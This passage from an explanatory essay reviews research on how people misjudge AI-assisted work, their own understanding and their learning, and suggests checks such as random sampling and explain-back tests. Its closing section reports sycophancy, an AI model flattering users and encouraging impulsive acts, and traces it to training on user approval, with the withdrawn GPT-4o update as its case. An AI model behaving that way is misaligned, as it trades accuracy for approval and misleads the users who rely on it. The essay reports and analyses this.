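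The formula holds only if the user never rejects a right answer. If she wrongly rejects a share *f* of them, apparent accuracy becomes *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*). An experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides values for *a*, *f* and *d*. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and earned money for each correct judgement. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Those who saw answers without explanations accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. So *a* is 50%, *f* is 39.6% and *d* is 45.8%, which makes the apparent accuracy 57.3%.

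That is close to the true 50%, but only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. The participants' judgements of individual answers were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They resembled Ben from the earlier example, whose average confidence was accurate but who could not tell which answers to recheck. A user can therefore be roughly right about a tool's reliability and still be unable to tell whether a particular answer is correct.

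Knowing the subject makes a large difference. Participants who saw only the answer and said they already knew how to solve the problem judged 80% of answers correctly. Those who said they could solve it with more time judged 47% correctly, no better than those who couldn't solve it at all. Few participants knew the solutions, so the 80% figure is rough. But the results suggest that vague familiarity with a subject may do little to help people spot errors.

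### Estimating one's own score

The analyst's impression is of the finished report, which combines the assistant's work with her own. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how well people judge such joint work. Participants answered 20 logical-reasoning problems from the American law-school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each. They rated their confidence in each answer and at the end estimated how many they had got right.

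All 246 participants in the first study used AI. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in earlier research and scored 9.5 on average. The second study had 452 participants, including a group without AI, and the researchers promised extra money for an accurate estimate.

| | Score out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI, first study | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
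| With AI, second study | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI, second study | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People who used AI scored about three and a half points higher than people who didn't, and overestimated their scores by nearly four. The second study does not support the claim in Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, that AI causes the overestimation. The group without AI overestimated by just as much, even with money offered for accuracy. In the first study the bias appeared larger with AI, but the comparison group came from an earlier project and had no such incentive. The second study's comparison is fairer because both groups worked under the same conditions.

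In the second study, AI raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5. The groups' estimates were far too high, but the difference between them was almost exactly right. In the first study, participants also estimated that they would have solved 11.6 problems alone, which implies that AI helped them solve about five more. The real gain was probably closer to three and a half, judging by the scores of people who worked without AI. On this task, participants were right that AI had helped them, though they exaggerated by how much, and they were much further from the truth about how many of their answers were correct.

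The participants also overrated ChatGPT, thinking it would have solved 17.7 of the problems by itself, when its average was 13.7. Many described copying the problem into the chat and accepting the reply, so they may have based their estimates of their own scores on their opinion of the tool. This can't fully explain their overconfidence, because the people without AI were equally overconfident. On average, users did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, though 55% of them in the first study and 59% in the second did better.

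Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly gave higher estimates of their scores and overestimated more, but did not score any higher. The correlations with overestimation were 0.21 and 0.20, so technical understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Participants also assessed their own AI literacy, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test scores too. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is too strong a claim for this evidence. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an expert user's impression is more accurate.

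### Overall estimates and single doubts

*Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of whether seeing an AI model's reasoning helps people judge their answers. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance. In it, 559 people solved ten problems of the same type with the model. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw its full reasoning and could then press a button to reveal the answer, and a third saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning.

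| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Own estimate | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Correlation between estimate and score | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Discrimination between right and wrong answers | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The last row shows the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer of theirs than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Ana, who could catch all of her assistant's errors by rechecking half of its answers, would score 0.92, and Ben would score 0.5.

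The participants were much closer to Ben. They were only five or six points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they were right than when they were wrong. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The groups scored between 0.29 and 0.34, but anyone who had left the slider at 50 for every problem would have scored 0.25. (The slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so some participants may not have meant their ratings as probabilities.)

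The study's design makes people look worse than they might in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included problems that the model got wrong, and it solved only five out of ten. People who had seen AI do well on similar problems had no way of knowing this. If the model had solved nine out of ten, an estimate of eight might have been too low. We therefore can't infer much about other tools or tasks from the size of the overestimate.

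The test was also short. If everyone had the same 60% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the actual figure was between 1.2 and 1.5. People's performance may have differed little apart from luck, so the correlation of 0.1 between their estimates and their scores is probably lower than it would be on a longer test. In the earlier studies, which had 20 problems, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.34 for people using AI. Even in those studies, people's estimates accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their scores.

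A user who thinks that "about eight out of ten" of her answers are right has therefore learned almost nothing about her true score. Her doubts about single answers are a little more informative. Discrimination was weak in the 2026 study, but it was above chance in all three groups and about 0.62 in the earlier two. Suppose an analyst with a discrimination of 0.59 rechecks the half of the assistant's answers that she trusts least. If her confidence follows a bell curve, she will find about 60% of the errors, compared with 50% if she picked half at random. The answers she doubts are worth rechecking, but she has little reason to assume that the others are right just because she doesn't doubt them.

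### Convincing answers

The participants had difficulty partly because the text of an answer doesn't reveal much about how likely it is to be right. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers contain some of this information, but a chat window doesn't usually display them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the user. They showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, asked how likely the answer was to be right, and compared people's confidence with the model's.

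| Model and questions | Discrimination by people | Discrimination by the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, about as well as in the law-school studies, while the models' probabilities did much better. These are older models, and the researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the gap may be different with current tools.

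Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, the models began some explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", and people's confidence dropped accordingly. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence tracked the accuracy of the answers more closely and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, the models had been told how much confidence to express, so a chatbot's ordinary "I'm sure" does not carry the same information.

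Being better at telling right answers from wrong ones did not lead to better answers, because the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the wrong ones. When they overruled the models on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the models had been right on 39% of those questions. So when an answer seems doubtful, it is better to look it up or ask someone who knows than to substitute a guess.

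An explanation can also persuade people without informing them. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw the reasoning the AI had produced before its answer and rated whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached that answer. When they found it helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and their judgements were right 56% of the time. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and were right 67% of the time. The feeling that an explanation helped was mainly a sign that they were about to agree with it. (Whether people really understand more after reading a fluent explanation is a separate matter.)

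Enjoyment may have a similar effect. In *Explaining Too Much*, people who saw the model's reasoning found the interaction more interesting and exciting than people who saw only answers. Participants who enjoyed it more also overestimated their scores more, even after accounting for how much they trusted the AI. The study didn't vary enjoyment independently, and enjoyment was closely tied to trust, so this is only weak evidence that enjoyment caused the overestimation. It is still a reason to be wary of treating a satisfying session as a sign of good work.

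Feeling that you have been careful is not enough either. The same participants rated how much they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when working with AI. People who gave themselves higher ratings overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.18.

### Checks a user can run

Some ways of working with AI reduce uncritical acceptance of its output, but people may not like them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that push people to think for themselves, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than having the AI explain its recommendations, the usual remedy at the time. But people tended to like and trust the designs less when they performed better with them, and the benefits went mainly to people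 who enjoy effortful thinking. A user who chooses working habits by how pleasant they are will probably drop the ones that catch errors.

The simplest such habit is to answer the question before consulting the assistant. The analyst could write down which three districts she expects to have the largest rise in arrears, and roughly how large each rise will be. If the assistant's draft differs from her predictions, she knows which districts to check. She also has a record of what she thought before seeing the draft. Fernandes and colleagues recommend that AI tools prompt users for their own reasoning before showing the model's.

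Their own results suggest that a user's answer is useful as a check only if she forms it before reading anything from the assistant. The group that saw the full reasoning had to press a button to reveal the model's answer, which the researchers hoped would prompt people to form their own. That group had the lowest scores and the largest overestimates, though it also used a different model from the other groups, one that did equally well on these problems. Its members had already read pages of the AI's reasoning before they reached the button, and nothing required them to commit to an answer. Only about a fifth described working out an answer and comparing it with the model's.

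When she doesn't know enough to answer first, she can ask the assistant to argue both for and against its answer. Of the five formats that Palod and colleagues tested, this one led people to accept the smallest share of wrong answers, 47% compared with 54% when they saw the answer alone. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones. Each format had only 25 participants, so the seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. Asking takes little effort, but it doesn't replace looking the answer up.

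A better test of the tool's accuracy is to **verify a random sample in full**. The analyst could number the claims in the draft, pick 20 with a random-number generator, and trace each one back to the rent records. If she picked the claims herself, she would choose the ones that look doubtful and learn nothing about the errors that look fine. Asking the same assistant whether its figures are right doesn't verify them.

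If four of the 20 claims are wrong, her best estimate is that 80% of the draft's claims are correct. If she marked the claims she doubted before she began, she can also see how many of the four she had doubted. Even if she finds no errors in the sample, the draft may still contain many. If 14% of all the claims were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in 20. If one wrong figure in the report could do serious damage, she needs to check every important figure.

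Sampling claims from the draft reveals false claims but not omissions, since the missing district isn't there to sample. To find omissions, she has to pick a few districts at random from the spreadsheet and ask whether the report should have mentioned them.

Finally, she can **plant known errors** to find out what share of errors she notices. A colleague changes ten figures in a draft and keeps a list, and the analyst reviews the draft as usual. If she catches four, *d* is about 40%. She can then rearrange the earlier formula to estimate the assistant's true accuracy from how accurate it seems:

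*a* = 1 − (1 − apparent accuracy) ÷ *d*

If 92% of the assistant's answers normally seem right to her and she catches four of ten planted errors, its true accuracy is about 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.4, or 80%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only ten planted errors. She might really notice anywhere from about 20% to 70% of errors, which would put the assistant's accuracy between 60% and 89%. That range is too wide for choosing between two tools, but it should be enough to stop her believing the 92%.

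The planted errors should resemble the ones the assistant makes, such as a figure from the wrong year, because typing mistakes are much easier to spot. She will read more carefully if she knows that a draft contains planted errors, so the colleague should add them to a few drafts over several months without saying which. The colleague must then check each finished report against the list of planted errors, so that none reaches the director.

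## Checking the impression of having understood or learned

To catch a planted error, the analyst has to know enough about rent arrears to see that a figure looks wrong. If she learned most of what she knows from the assistant, she may feel well informed but still be unable to do this. Ylikoski (2009) argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that understanding is an ability, not a feeling. Someone who understands a thing can work out what would happen if part of it changed. The feeling usually comes with the ability, but people can have either without the other.

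### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Their procedure, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski both describe, had five steps:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
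3. They wrote out how a few of these things work, with each step causing the next, and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and gave another rating.
5. They read a short explanation by an expert and rated their original understanding once more.

Ratings dropped at each stage, and participants were often shocked at how little they knew. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices, in studies with 607 people in total.

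Explaining something once causes a fairly modest drop in how well people think they understand it. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and rate all six again. Ratings for the explained device fell by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 62% of people would have become less confident and 38% more confident.

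People judge some other kinds of knowledge much better. They are fairly accurate about whether they know a country's capital, the plot of a film or how to cook pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that the illusion is absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories than for mechanisms. So a user who says a chatbot taught them how to make a pivot table deserves more trust than one who says it taught them how inflation works.

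Keil suggested four reasons why people misjudge their grasp of mechanisms, and all four seem likely to apply to someone reading a chatbot's explanation:

- People mistake what they can see for what they remember. A bicycle looks easy to explain while it is standing in front of you, and so does an explanation that is still on the screen.
- Knowing the name and purpose of a part feels like knowing how the part works.
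- It is hard to tell when an explanation is complete, so people don't notice that theirs stops early.
- People rarely explain mechanisms to anyone, so they seldom find out that they can't.

People may also misread the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that when people rate how well they understand a device, they may be thinking of how to operate it. If so, they are first answering an easier question, not overestimating how well they understand the mechanism. This can't be the whole explanation, because explaining still lowered ratings in two experiments where Meyers and colleagues told participants that understanding meant being able to describe every step and how it causes the next. But Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found that first ratings were more accurate when people had been told to think about the physical mechanism, so "could I explain each step?"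 is a better question to ask yourself than "do I get it?"

### Why confidence falls on other topics too

Meyers and colleagues found that after people tried to explain how a zipper works, they also gave lower ratings to their understanding of unrelated things, such as how snow forms. This doesn't fit well with what psychologists usually assume, which is that explaining a zipper makes people notice gaps in what they know about zippers. The participants had not tried to explain snow, so they can't have discovered any gaps there.

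Ratings may fall simply because people are answering the same question a second time. Two of the three experiments therefore included a comparison group that received a description of a bedroom and had nothing to explain. Explaining one thing still lowered people's confidence about other things. More people dropped out of the explanation group than the comparison group, so those who remained may have been unusually reflective. Meyers and colleagues doubt that this produced the result, because the effect was smaller in the experiment with more uneven dropout.

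A drop in confidence after a failed explanation may be partly a general loss of confidence, which can improve calibration but not discrimination. Someone who lowers all six ratings by one point still doesn't know which of the six devices they understand. To find out, they have to check where their explanation breaks down.

### Explanations from search engines and chatbots

People can also become more confident about topics they have done nothing to learn about. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some participants look up answers online to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when the comparison group had read the same text, and even when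 the search engine returned nothing useful. Their ratings were not higher for questions about their own lives, which a search engine can't answer.

Fisher and colleagues concluded that people who search the internet partly mistake access to information for knowledge of their own. But the participants might reasonably have been counting the internet as part of what they knew. To test this, the researchers asked people to choose the brain scan that would best match their own brain activity while they explained the topics. Those who had searched chose more active brains, which suggests that they thought the knowledge was in their heads. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as AI makes answers even easier to get.

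*Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment that tested this with a chatbot. The researchers gave 102 university students four questions and asked them to predict how well they could explain the answers. Before predicting, one group asked a custom version of ChatGPT the questions and received answers the researchers had checked in advance. A second group received the same answers without a chatbot, and a control group received nothing. All the students then wrote their explanations and rated them.

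The gap between prediction and later self-rating was largest in the chatbot group. This group also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who had received the same texts directly, according to human coders and to measures such as length and similarity of meaning. The second result is more important because, given what Meyers and colleagues found, a fall in self-ratings alone might only mean that the students had become more modest.

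The experiment doesn't show why. Students may read a chatbot's answer less closely because they expect to be able to ask again, or because asking the question already feels like part of the work. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since each group had only about 34 students. And because the answers were fixed, students couldn't ask about a step they found confusing, as a good learner might with a chatbot.

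A second experiment found that AI-written study guides didn't harm learning, but didn't improve it overall either. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), people read passages about the natural and social sciences, then either reread them, reviewed a study guide written by ChatGPT, or reviewed a ChatGPT guide with blanks to fill in. People enjoyed both kinds of guide more than rereading, but scored no higher overall on a multiple-choice test. Those who used the guide with blanks did better on the questions that matched the blanks. They were also less overconfident and better at telling which passages they had understood, because filling in the blanks tested their memory in a way that reading a finished summary did not.

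People can also overestimate how well they understand the AI itself. Before chatbots were common, researchers hoped to make AI systems more transparent by showing users which facts had influenced each prediction. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such explanations taught people how a system behaved. Participants played private lenders on a website and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The display coloured each fact about the borrower according to its Shapley value, which is the fact's share of the difference between this prediction and the average one. If the average risk is 30% and one borrower's is 45%, the Shapley values for that borrower add up to 15 percentage points.

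Values that explain a single prediction don't show how the effect of one fact depends on the others. A bad credit record, for example, might matter a great deal for one borrower and hardly at all for another. In two studies of a simple system that used seven facts about each borrower, one supervised with 40 people and one online with 107, participants lowered their estimate of how well they understood the system after researchers tested them. A user who has read a chatbot's reasons for a few answers presumably has even less basis for thinking she knows how it will behave on the next one.

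### Doing well with the tool and learning from it

Someone can understand an explanation today and be unable to use it next month. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, how well a person does during practice, from learning, the change that remains afterwards. AI can improve performance without the user learning anything, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments have repeatedly found better results with AI but equal or lower ability without it, though the effects depend heavily on how the tool was designed.

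In the best-known of these experiments, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school over four mathematics sessions (*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam without notes or AI. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a tutor version that used solutions and advice from teachers to give hints without revealing answers, and the rest with only their books and notes.

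| Compared with pupils without AI | Ordinary chatbot | Tutor version |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score without AI | 17% lower | No clear difference |
| What the pupils believed | They had not learned less | They had done better in the exam |

Both groups were too optimistic. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot had learned less and didn't notice. Pupils with the tutor version had learned about as much as those without AI but thought they had done better. Their practice scores had been more than twice as high, and they took this as a sign of what they could do alone.

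The tutor version shows that harm isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show which feature prevented it. The ordinary chatbot got the problems right only about half the time, while the tutor had the correct solutions. The pupils may have benefited from having to work out the answers, from receiving fewer wrong ones, or both. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove one source of harm but also make copying the answer more tempting.

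### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All of them could read the instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

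The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Those with AI finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it. A manager who looked only at the finished code would have concluded that the AI group had done better.

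Mistakes may have helped people learn. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works. But typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores.

In this study, people's impressions were right about which group had learned more. Programmers without AI rated their own learning higher on a seven-point scale. Several of those with AI were dissatisfied. One wrote that they had become lazy and had read the introduction to Trio less closely than usual, and another felt that there were "still a lot of gaps" in their understanding. Both groups reported enjoying the tasks, so enjoyment didn't indicate which group had learned more.

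However, Shen and Tamkin asked these questions after the quiz. Programmers who have just failed to explain a piece of code have good evidence that they didn't learn much, and might have answered differently before the quiz. The quiz can't have fully corrected their impressions, since both groups found it about equally difficult although one did worse. Bastani's pupils had also taken their exam before they said how they had done. A test improves people's impressions only if they can tell how badly it went, and people often overestimate their scores. Marking the answers avoids this problem.

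Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers who had AI into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
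| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The programmers who asked the AI for explanations did about as well on the quiz as those without AI, who averaged about two thirds. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more skilled. The table is a good reason to try asking more questions, but it doesn't prove that switching from the first row's approach to the last's would raise a programmer's score by 26 points.

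*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same difficulty with cause and effect, though it at least measured ability beforehand. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. When requesting help cost less, people requested it more often, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. How often you asked for the answer is probably a better clue to how much you learned than how many puzzles you solved.

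*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work but gain very different amounts of skill. So someone looking back on a month of their own AI-assisted work can't judge from the output alone how much they have learned. Even if all their programs work, they may not be able to write the next one on their own.

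### Feeling that you learned less when you learned more

People can also underestimate how much they have learned. *Measuring Actual Learning versus Feeling of Learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. In one, an experienced instructor gave a polished lecture and solved sample problems while students took notes. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The researchers randomly assigned students to one method for a class on one topic, then switched them to the other method for a second topic. Both methods used the same handouts and covered the same content.

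After each class, the students took a test and said how much they felt they had learned. Students who had worked on the problems themselves scored about half a standard deviation higher, enough to move an average student above roughly two thirds of the others. But they felt they had learned less, by a similar margin. If the university had chosen its teaching method by asking students which class taught them more, it would have chosen the less effective one.

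The students likely judged how much they had learned by how easy the material was to follow. A good lecture is easy to follow, while working on a problem you can't yet solve makes you aware of how much you don't know. Beginners are especially likely to misread these feelings, because they don't know enough to judge their progress directly. The experiment didn't involve AI, but a chatbot that explains everything clearly on request is much like the polished lecture. A student who has spent an hour struggling with a problem may feel that the chatbot would have taught her more, even if it wouldn't have.

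Frustration does not show that someone is learning. The students in the problem-solving class were working on well-chosen problems and soon received the solutions. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who made more errors learned more and felt that they had. As with time savings, no fixed correction to people's impressions of their learning would work for everyone.

### Is the feeling of understanding evidence?

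Philosophers of science have debated whether the feeling of understanding is evidence of anything. J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that it is not. He thought that accuracy makes an explanation good, and that the satisfying sense of having grasped it comes largely from overconfidence and hindsight bias, which makes events seem more predictable than they were. People have felt this satisfaction about many theories that turned out to be false.

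Ylikoski agrees that the feeling is highly fallible but finds Trout's argument weak. Trout relied on research showing that people are overconfident in general, which other researchers have criticised, and he cited no studies of how people judge explanations. Rozenblit and Keil did study this, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion than Trout's. People misjudge how well they know facts and procedures less badly than how well they understand mechanisms, so the feeling of knowing is not worthless everywhere.

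Stephen Grimm replied to Trout in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009) that the feeling of understanding can be reliable if a person's background beliefs are mostly accurate. On his view, an explanation feels right when it fits what the person already believes about the world. An explanation that fits mostly accurate beliefs is more likely to be true, but if the beliefs are mistaken, a false explanation can fit them just as well as a true one.

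The experiments give Grimm some support. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged the AI's answers well only when they already knew how to solve the problem. The Harvard students, who were new to the subject, misjudged which class had taught them more. But people mostly ask chatbots to explain things they don't know much about, so Grimm's condition tends to fail when they most want to rely on the feeling. It is also hard for them to tell whether they meet the condition, since people with mistaken beliefs usually think their beliefs are accurate.

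In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that people use a sense of clarity as a signal that they have thought about something enough. They need such a signal because nobody has time to investigate everything. But anyone who can give people a sense of clarity without real understanding can get them to stop asking questions at a convenient point. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything at once, and rankings and scores that make a complicated matter look simple.

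Keil had also suggested that people use their sense of understanding to decide when to stop searching, so the first half of Nguyen's argument is fairly widely shared. It would explain why students who had questioned a chatbot wrote worse explanations than students who had read the same text. They may have felt finished sooner, but the experiment didn't show that. To test the idea, researchers would have to make an explanation feel clearer without adding information, and count how many further questions people asked.

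There is better evidence that people can be made to feel they understand something when they don't. Fisher and colleagues increased this feeling by having people search the internet for something else, and a polished lecture increased it while teaching less. Nobody in those experiments was trying to manipulate anyone. A smooth explanation can lead people to stop asking questions too early even when its source has no motive to make them stop.

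Trout's conclusion therefore seems too strong, at least for everyday learning. The feeling is some evidence when a person knows the surrounding subject well, or is judging whether they know a fact or can carry out a procedure. It is much weaker evidence that a newcomer has understood a mechanism. Nguyen's argument also gives people a reason to ask one more question when an explanation suddenly seems clear.

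It is less certain whether people can train the feeling to be more accurate. In 2009 Ylikoski knew of no studies on improving people's judgements of explanations, and research on reading made him doubt that it would be easy. Klopukh's study guides with blanks are a small encouraging sign, though the improvement came from testing people on the material rather than from any lasting change in how they judged themselves.

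### An explain-back test

A learner can avoid relying on the feeling of having understood by trying to explain the topic without help and having someone mark the explanation. Suppose the analyst notices that the share of tenants in arrears fell in both of the charity's districts but rose overall. This looks impossible to her, so she asks a chatbot.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| East district | 80 of 800 tenants (10%) | 40 of 500 tenants (8%) |
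| West district | 60 of 200 tenants (30%) | 140 of 500 tenants (28%) |
| Both districts | 140 of 1,000 tenants (14%) | 180 of 1,000 tenants (18%) |

The chatbot explains that more of the tenants now live in the west, where arrears are higher, and that this shift outweighed the improvement in each district. The explanation seems clear to her. She closes the chat and does the following.

She predicts that she will score nine out of ten now and eight in a week. A predicted score is more useful than a rating such as "I understand it well" because she can compare it directly with the result.

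**She explains the topic from memory.** She writes down each step and how it leads to the next, without looking at the chat or the table. If she gets stuck, she leaves a gap and carries on, since she is looking for the gaps.

**She answers "what if" questions.** A colleague who knows statistics sets two questions that the chatbot's explanation didn't cover, and gives her the table to work with. Such questions are harder to answer by repeating remembered phrases. On Ylikoski's account of understanding, they are also the most direct test, because she has to work out what would change and what would not.

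A colleague marks the answers using a textbook and a scoring sheet written in advance, with two points for each complete answer and one for a partial answer.

| What the answer should contain | Now | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| The overall rate is an average in which the larger district counts for more | 2 | 2 |
| A larger share of tenants now lives in the district with more arrears | 2 | 1 |
| The effect of that change was larger than the fall in each district | 1 | 0 |
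| If the split had stayed at 800 and 200, the overall rate would have been 12% | 1 | 1 |
| If both districts had equal rates, changing the split could not have raised the overall rate | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 10** | **6** | **4** |

She overestimated her score by three points on the first day and by four a week later. Her answers to individual items are more useful than the totals because they show that she can say what happened to the tenants but can't reliably say why it mattered. Rozenblit and Keil found the same sort of gap when they asked people about zippers. Rereading the whole chat would mostly repeat what she already knows. She should ask about the steps she missed, work through an example with different numbers, and try those items again.

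For the delayed test, the colleague should use a new example, such as waiting times at two clinics, so that she can't get points by remembering last week's answers. She shouldn't study the topic in between, or the second score will no longer show how much she retained. Taking the first test may also raise the second score, because recalling something makes it easier to recall again. If she normally just reads a chatbot's answer and moves on, she probably remembers less than the test suggests.

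If no colleague is available, she could ask the chatbot to write the "what if" questions. But it shouldn't mark her answers without an independent source, because it may well mark a mistake it taught her as correct.

A full test takes two people perhaps half an hour, so it makes sense only for things she will need to use without help. If she just wants to format a chart, she can try it and see whether it works. But if she will have to defend the arrears figures to the director without the assistant, it is better to discover the missing step beforehand.

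## Checking the impression when the tool is built to please

The company that makes the analyst's assistant benefits from her approval, while the colleague who marks her answers has nothing to gain by being generous. The company may use the approval of customers like her to train the assistant and choose which version to release. This can produce sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. People misjudge their speed and understanding even when nobody is trying to impress them. A good impression is even weaker evidence that a tool helps if the company selected the tool for the impressions it makes.

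### How approval enters a model

A chatbot starts out as a model that predicts text. To make it useful, developers collect people's judgements of its answers, often by showing them two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these judgements. During further training, the preference model scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well.

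People usually judge an answer soon after reading it, when they know whether they like it but not whether it worked. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that most datasets of these judgments capture short-term preferences, which may differ from what is good for users in the long run. Developers now also train on other material, such as examples generated from written principles, but human feedback remains central.

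Users' approval also matters when a company chooses between versions of a tool. In an A/B test, the company gives different versions to different users and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use among the data the company looks at in these tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025.

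An OpenAI spokesperson said that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people may also come back for company or praise. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, but either way, frequent use was not a sign that someone was doing well.

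### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

While training this version, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In A/B tests, people preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.

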